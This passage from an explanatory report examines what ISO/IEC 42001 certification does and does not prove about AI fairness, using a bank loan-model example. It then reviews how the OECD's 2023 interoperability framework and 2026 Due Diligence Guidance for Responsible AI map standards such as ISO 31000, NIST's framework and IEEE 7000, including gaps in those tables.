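| Approved, as a share of all applicants | 60% | 48% |

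The model passes the bank's test but would fail one that allowed a gap of no more than five percentage points between the approval rates of all men and all women. ISO/IEC 42001 does not favour either test. The bank also has to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid, since it never lent to them, and a poor estimate could hide unfair treatment.

The audit would produce good evidence on principle 1.5. The auditors could confirm that the bank assessed the risks, assigned responsibility for the model, tested it against a stated criterion and had managers accept the remaining risk. If the bank selected the relevant controls, the auditors could also find evidence on traceability in its logs and data records, and on robustness in its test results.

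The evidence on transparency would be weaker, because the "users" who receive information about the model may be the bank's loan officers. A rejected applicant might then learn very little.

Whether the bank treats applicants fairly, as principle 1.2 requires, depends on the criterion it chose. That choice is partly constrained because the bank's policy must include a commitment to obey the law, which may prohibit some kinds of unequal treatment. However, an audit of the management system does not determine whether the model is lawful. A failed fairness test would not automatically stop the bank from using the model. Annex B advises an organisation in that position to reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiencies.

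### What a certificate proves

The bank's certificate attests to its processes but doesn't show that its model is trustworthy. A bank could follow every procedure, carefully document a weak fairness criterion and still turn down people who deserved a loan. Customers may not notice the difference, especially when firms that sell related services blur it. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, from the accounting and advisory firm BDO, claims that the requirements "help ensure an AI system is fair, transparent, secure, and accountable", which is a stronger claim than the certificate supports.

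Defenders of the standard can reply that one text has to serve organisations of every kind. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommendation service could be deadly in medical diagnosis, so a single pass mark for all AI systems would make little sense. Process checks also have an advantage over a one-off product test, because the management system obliges the organisation to keep checking. A model that performs well in March may perform badly in September because its developers have updated it or its users have changed.

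ISO/IEC 42006 also allows certification to be combined with product tests. A body that certifies AI products can include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its scheme and avoid repeating checks, but it still has to assess the product.

In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* shows how the two might be used together. It matches the controls in Annex A with AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems. For example, it pairs the controls on a system's life cycle with AI Verify's items on robustness, fairness and explainability, among others. Because it matches whole groups of controls, it shows where tests could support the management system but does not set a score that the bank's model would have to reach.

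The standard's defenders have a good explanation for why ISO/IEC 42001 contains no pass marks, but a certificate alone still does not prove that a company's AI is fair. A customer who wants evidence of fairness should ask for test results on the particular system, along with the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability.

### Uptake, effects and adoption in Europe

There seems to be no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of ISO's worldwide count, covers 16 management standards but not this one. It reports about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. It also includes a standard with only 26 certificates, so low numbers alone probably do not explain the absence of ISO/IEC 42001. The survey may not have added it yet.

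Most other evidence of uptake comes from companies with a commercial interest in certification. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its certification in August 2026 and said the experience would help it advise clients. Oracle describes itself as one of the first cloud providers to seek certification. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) refers to "a new certification market". According to BDO, certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally, which is plausible because a certificate is most valuable to companies that have to reassure customers.

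These sources show that some large firms consider a certificate worth having. They do not measure whether certified organisations have fairer systems or fewer incidents. Companies that seek certification may already be more careful than others, so to find out, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without certificates, or the same organisations before and after certification.

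The standard is now part of the official European catalogue. The public enquiry on CEN's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, opened on 20 November 2025. CEN approved ISO's text without changes on 13 March 2026, almost two years before the publication date forecast in the draft's catalogue entry. As with ISO/IEC 22989, national standards bodies had to adopt the text, here by September 2026, but companies can choose whether to use it.

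Even with CEN's approval, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

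## How has the OECD matched standards with its aims for trustworthy AI?

The OECD has mainly compared the steps that standards and other frameworks set out for organisations to manage AI risks. In 2023 it concluded that the frameworks set out much the same process, and in February 2026 it published tables relating the provisions of different frameworks. It also lists standards in two public databases. None of this work rates how well a standard protects people.

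### The 2023 comparison of risk frameworks

In 2023 a company that wanted to manage AI risks could choose among several frameworks, including:

- ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risks of any kind
- ISO/IEC 23894, in which SC 42 adapts ISO 31000 to AI and keeps its clause structure
- the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from NIST with four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage
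- IEEE 7000, a process for dealing with ethical concerns while engineers design a system

The OECD was concerned that a growing number of incompatible frameworks would make trustworthy AI more costly to achieve, and therefore less effective and harder to enforce. It asked its expert group on AI risk and accountability to look for common ground among them. The group planned to cover texts from ISO, the IEEE, NIST, the EU and its standards bodies, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD itself.

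The group compared each framework with four steps set out in the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*:

1. **Define** the scope, the context and the criteria for judging risks, including which AI principles apply and who is involved.
2. **Assess** the risks to individuals, groups and society, and how likely and harmful they are. Small risks can add up to a large one.
3. **Treat** the risks by stopping, preventing or reducing harm, in proportion to its likelihood and extent.
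4. **Govern** the process by building a culture of risk management, monitoring the results, keeping records and consulting the people concerned.

The OECD calls this its interoperability framework. Interoperability here means an organisation can use work done under one framework to meet another. The expert group planned to match each framework with the four steps first, then compare concepts and terminology and look for gaps.

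The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) finds that all the frameworks it analyses follow a "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent" process. Two steps are functionally equivalent if they do the same job under different names, but other steps may only look alike.

The OECD had drawn its four steps partly from ISO 31000, NIST's framework and its own guidance for business, so their agreement with the steps was almost guaranteed. The finding is more informative about frameworks that the OECD had not used as sources.

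While the comparison was under way, Caira (2023) reported in the presentation *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* that most of the differences concerned the "govern" step. One reason may be that "govern" combines several activities that other frameworks arrange differently. For example, ISO 31000 makes monitoring a separate step, while NIST includes it in a broader step on internal governance.

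The frameworks also differ in scope and in whose harm they cover. The OECD addressed these differences more fully in its 2026 guidance for companies.

### The 2026 guidance and its tables

The OECD (2026) turned the expert group's work into practical advice in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Two OECD committees approved the text on 26 January 2026. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it came out on 19 February. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, which is voluntary for companies.

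The guidance is meant to help companies follow both the Principles and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments on responsible business conduct, which broadly means contributing to society while avoiding harm to people and the environment. Due diligence is how a company finds, prevents and deals with such harm, including harm connected with its suppliers and customers.

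The OECD addresses three groups of companies: those that supply inputs such as data, computing power or money; those that build and run AI systems; and those that use them. The audience therefore includes investors in AI start-ups and shops that buy chatbots.

The guidance has six steps. Each begins with a "roadmap", a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The roadmap for step 1 covers 18 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and Singapore's AI Verify. The table below gives the OECD's entries for three sets of standards and guidance. Its second column matches the six steps with the four steps of 2023, but this matching is unofficial.

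| Step in the 2026 guidance | Step in the 2023 framework | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management | Govern | Clauses 5.1–5.4 (ISO/IEC 23894 only) | Govern | Clauses 6 and 7 |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | Define; assess | Clauses 6.3 and 6.4 | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1–5 | Clauses 8 and 9 |
| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harm | Treat | Clause 6.5 | Map 1; Manage 1–4 | Clause 10 |
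| 4. Track the results | Govern | Clause 6.6 | Measure 1 and 4 | None listed |
| 5. Communicate what the company has done | Govern | Clause 6.7 | Manage 4 | Clause 11 |
| 6. Provide or support a remedy | No separate step | None listed | None listed | None listed |

A glossary explains how the frameworks use eight terms or groups of terms. According to the OECD, its own terms "define" and "identify", NIST's "map" and ISO 31000's "scope" generally refer to the same broad set of actions.

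Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants. It has worked through NIST's Map function and recorded the software's purpose, the data it uses, and its likely effects on individuals, groups and society. One customer then asks whether the company follows ISO 31000, and another asks about the OECD guidance. The company can see from the OECD's tables that its records are relevant to clause 6.3 of ISO 31000 and to step 2 of the guidance, so it can reuse them instead of starting two new studies.

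The two activities share a label but differ in scope. The company's NIST records cover one product, while "identify" in the OECD's due diligence process means looking across the whole business and its commercial relationships for where serious harm is most likely. Even excellent records may omit the contractor whose workers label the training data, or a customer known for punishing union members.

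The OECD deals with such differences by using "define" broadly enough to cover every version. A company that has completed NIST's Map function has therefore done part of the OECD's "define" step and has to work out for itself what remains.

The tables and the glossary are not always consistent. In the glossary, the OECD matches NIST's "measure" with "assess", which belongs to step 2 of the guidance. In the roadmap, it lists Measure under step 4, on tracking results. NIST uses measurement for both purposes, but a company that relied on the step 2 table alone would not find Measure there. Measure 2, which covers testing a system for qualities such as safety and fairness, does not appear in any of the six tables.

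The OECD warns that its roadmap is "not an equivalency framework", because other frameworks may differ in the scope and nature of their expectations. A company can use the tables to find relevant clauses, but not to prove that it has met them.

### Gaps in other frameworks

The step 6 table is the shortest and has no entry for ISO, IEC, IEEE or NIST documents, or for the EU's AI Act. The OECD says that existing frameworks cover remedies and consulting the people affected less comprehensively, and that its own approach fills some of those gaps.

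OECD Watch, a civil society network, complains in *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the OECD only implies these gaps. The complaint is fair, because the OECD names the two weak subjects but not the frameworks that are weak on them, so readers have to infer those from missing rows.

Those conclusions can be wrong. For example, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's effects on human rights has a part called "Access to Remedies". The OECD lists it in the table for step 3, on preventing harm, but not in the table for step 6.

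The six tables also omit ISO/IEC 42001's controls on reporting harm (A.8.3) and on suppliers (A.10.3). Complaints and business relationships are central to the OECD's approach, so a company that relied on the tables could underestimate the standard in the areas where the OECD says other frameworks fall short. The OECD is still right that ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a remedy, since a complaints channel is not one.

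In the glossary, the OECD compares its definition of an AI system with those of the EU, NIST and others, but omits the differing definition in ISO/IEC 22989.

### The same steps with different levels of protection

Two companies that both define, assess, treat and govern their risks would have the same process under the OECD's 2023 comparison, even if they protect people very differently. For example, one might withdraw a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, while the other accepts one in 100.

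The companies may also disagree about what a risk is. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) explains that in ISO 31000 and related standards, a risk can be a positive or negative deviation from an organisation's objectives or expectations. NIST also allows for positive and negative effects. By contrast, the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises take what the OECD calls an "outward-facing approach", defining risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society.

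Suppose a company sells software that checks welfare claims and wrongly rejects 300 people a year. The company expects 2% of them to win compensation of €5,000 each, and fixing the fault would cost it €100,000 a year.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly rejected | | 300 a year |
| People who win compensation | 300 × 2% | 6 a year |
| Expected cost to the company | 6 × €5,000 | €30,000 a year |
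| Cost of correcting the fault | | €100,000 a year |

Leaving the fault alone saves the company €70,000 a year if it counts only its own losses. To count harm to others, it has to consider all 300 people, including the 294 who never receive compensation.

A company that uses ISO 31000 can make protecting people one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to consider the consequences for individuals and society. But a company can also follow the general process in ISO 31000 with mostly commercial objectives, which the OECD's definition of risk does not allow.

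### The OECD's answer

The OECD wants companies to deal first with the most severe and most likely harm. It judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how reversible it is. One of its examples of widespread harm is a biased welfare system that cancels aid for thousands of families. Low compensation costs would not be a good reason for a software company to rank such a fault last.

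What a company should do next depends on its part in the harm. The OECD distinguishes three cases:

| The company's part | What the OECD expects |
|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair what has already happened |
| It contributes substantially to harm | Stop contributing, help to repair the harm, and use its influence on the others involved |
| A business partner causes harm linked to the company's products or operations | Use its influence to make the partner prevent or reduce the harm |

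In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company buys images from another firm to develop an AI system that detects skin cancer. That firm's workers label thousands of images, some graphic, and many suffer mental health problems without support. The developer did not cause the harm, but its purchase links it to the firm, so it should press for better conditions. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may eventually be contributing to the harm.

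An assessment of the cancer system alone could easily miss these workers, who would be harmed even if the system were accurate, secure and fair to patients.

In the guidance, the OECD also describes the Principles as outcomes against which companies should assess risks and decide what they have to prevent. This connects the process to the aims of trustworthy AI more directly than the 2023 comparison did.

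The OECD is clear about whose harm counts, but it does not set a level of protection. It suggests that companies choose their own thresholds for acceptable risk, and it calls due diligence "a standard of improvement", not of perfection. The welfare software company could decide to reduce wrongful rejections from 300 to 100 in the first year. The company would still decide whether 100 is acceptable, unless the law sets a limit.

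People who think a company has ignored the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises can take a case to a National Contact Point, a government-backed office that promotes the Guidelines and offers mediation. The office must issue a final statement. This process gives a rejected welfare claimant, for example, a way to challenge the company from outside, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not.

OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not list the many kinds of harm AI can do to human rights, workers and the environment. The OECD chose not to tie the text to particular risks so that it would not become outdated. The guidance does give examples of high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs and scoring loan applicants, but a company whose product is not among them gets less help. The OECD's reason is sensible for the main text, but the OECD could have listed harms in an annex and kept that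 up to date.

### Two databases that list standards

The OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI helps people find tools by objective, such as fairness, transparency or safety. It includes technical standards, and its entry *ISO/IEC 5338:2023*, for example, describes SC 42's standard for the processes in an AI system's life cycle.

The OECD states that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools in the Catalogue, so a listing is not a mark of quality. The AI Standards Hub, a separate initiative, compiled the information on ISO/IEC 5338. The standard's page invites users to describe their experience with it, but shows no examples of use.

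The Policy Navigator is a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. An OECD analyst added ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 to it on 2 July 2026. The OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026) summarises the standard clause by clause. It quotes the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value", but it does not discuss how this purpose differs from the OECD's focus on harm to others.

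In its Navigator, the OECD classifies ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance and as an "intergovernmental or supranational" initiative. Neither label fits, because the standard sets auditable requirements and national standards bodies approved it. An official who found it there could mistake it for an agreement between governments, like the Principles.

No one seems to have published a count of SC 42's standards in either database. A count would show how much of the committee's work the OECD has made easier to find, but not how good the standards are.

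### Do companies and regulators use the comparisons?

There is little public evidence that companies use the OECD's comparisons. Most of it comes from organisations that promote the guidance or advise on it. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), calls the guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management. The law firm Reed Smith's *New OECD guidance for organizations to shape their AI governance framework* suggests that organisations plan their AI governance around it. OECD Watch criticises the guidance but recommends that civil society groups cite it in complaints.

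None of these sources names a company that has changed its practice or saved money by using the tables. The guidance is less than ten months old, so the lack of examples is not yet evidence that it has failed.

When the OECD launched the guidance, it promised an online tool for later in 2026, which might make the comparisons easier to use. AusNCP expected it in the week of 29 June. RBCroatia's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026) reported in July that a tool covering 20 policies was available, but that tool compares rules on due diligence in general. It is unclear whether the one for AI frameworks has appeared.

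The expert group also planned to study how well certification schemes align with the OECD's standards on AI and responsible business conduct. No results seem to be public. Such a study could be more useful to customers than another table of clauses, because it could help them judge how strongly a certificate indicates responsible conduct.

The OECD (2024) told a United Nations advisory body that the European Commission, ISO, CEN-CENELEC and NIST were using the expert group to coordinate some of their work on risk scales. This was two years before the guidance came out, and the OECD did not say what the coordination had produced.

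Lawmakers can also refer to frameworks directly. Under Colorado's original AI Act, a company could base a legal defence on NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Colorado passed the law in 2024, after the OECD's first comparison, and repealed and replaced it in 2026. There is no sign that its lawmakers relied on the OECD's work when they chose the two frameworks.
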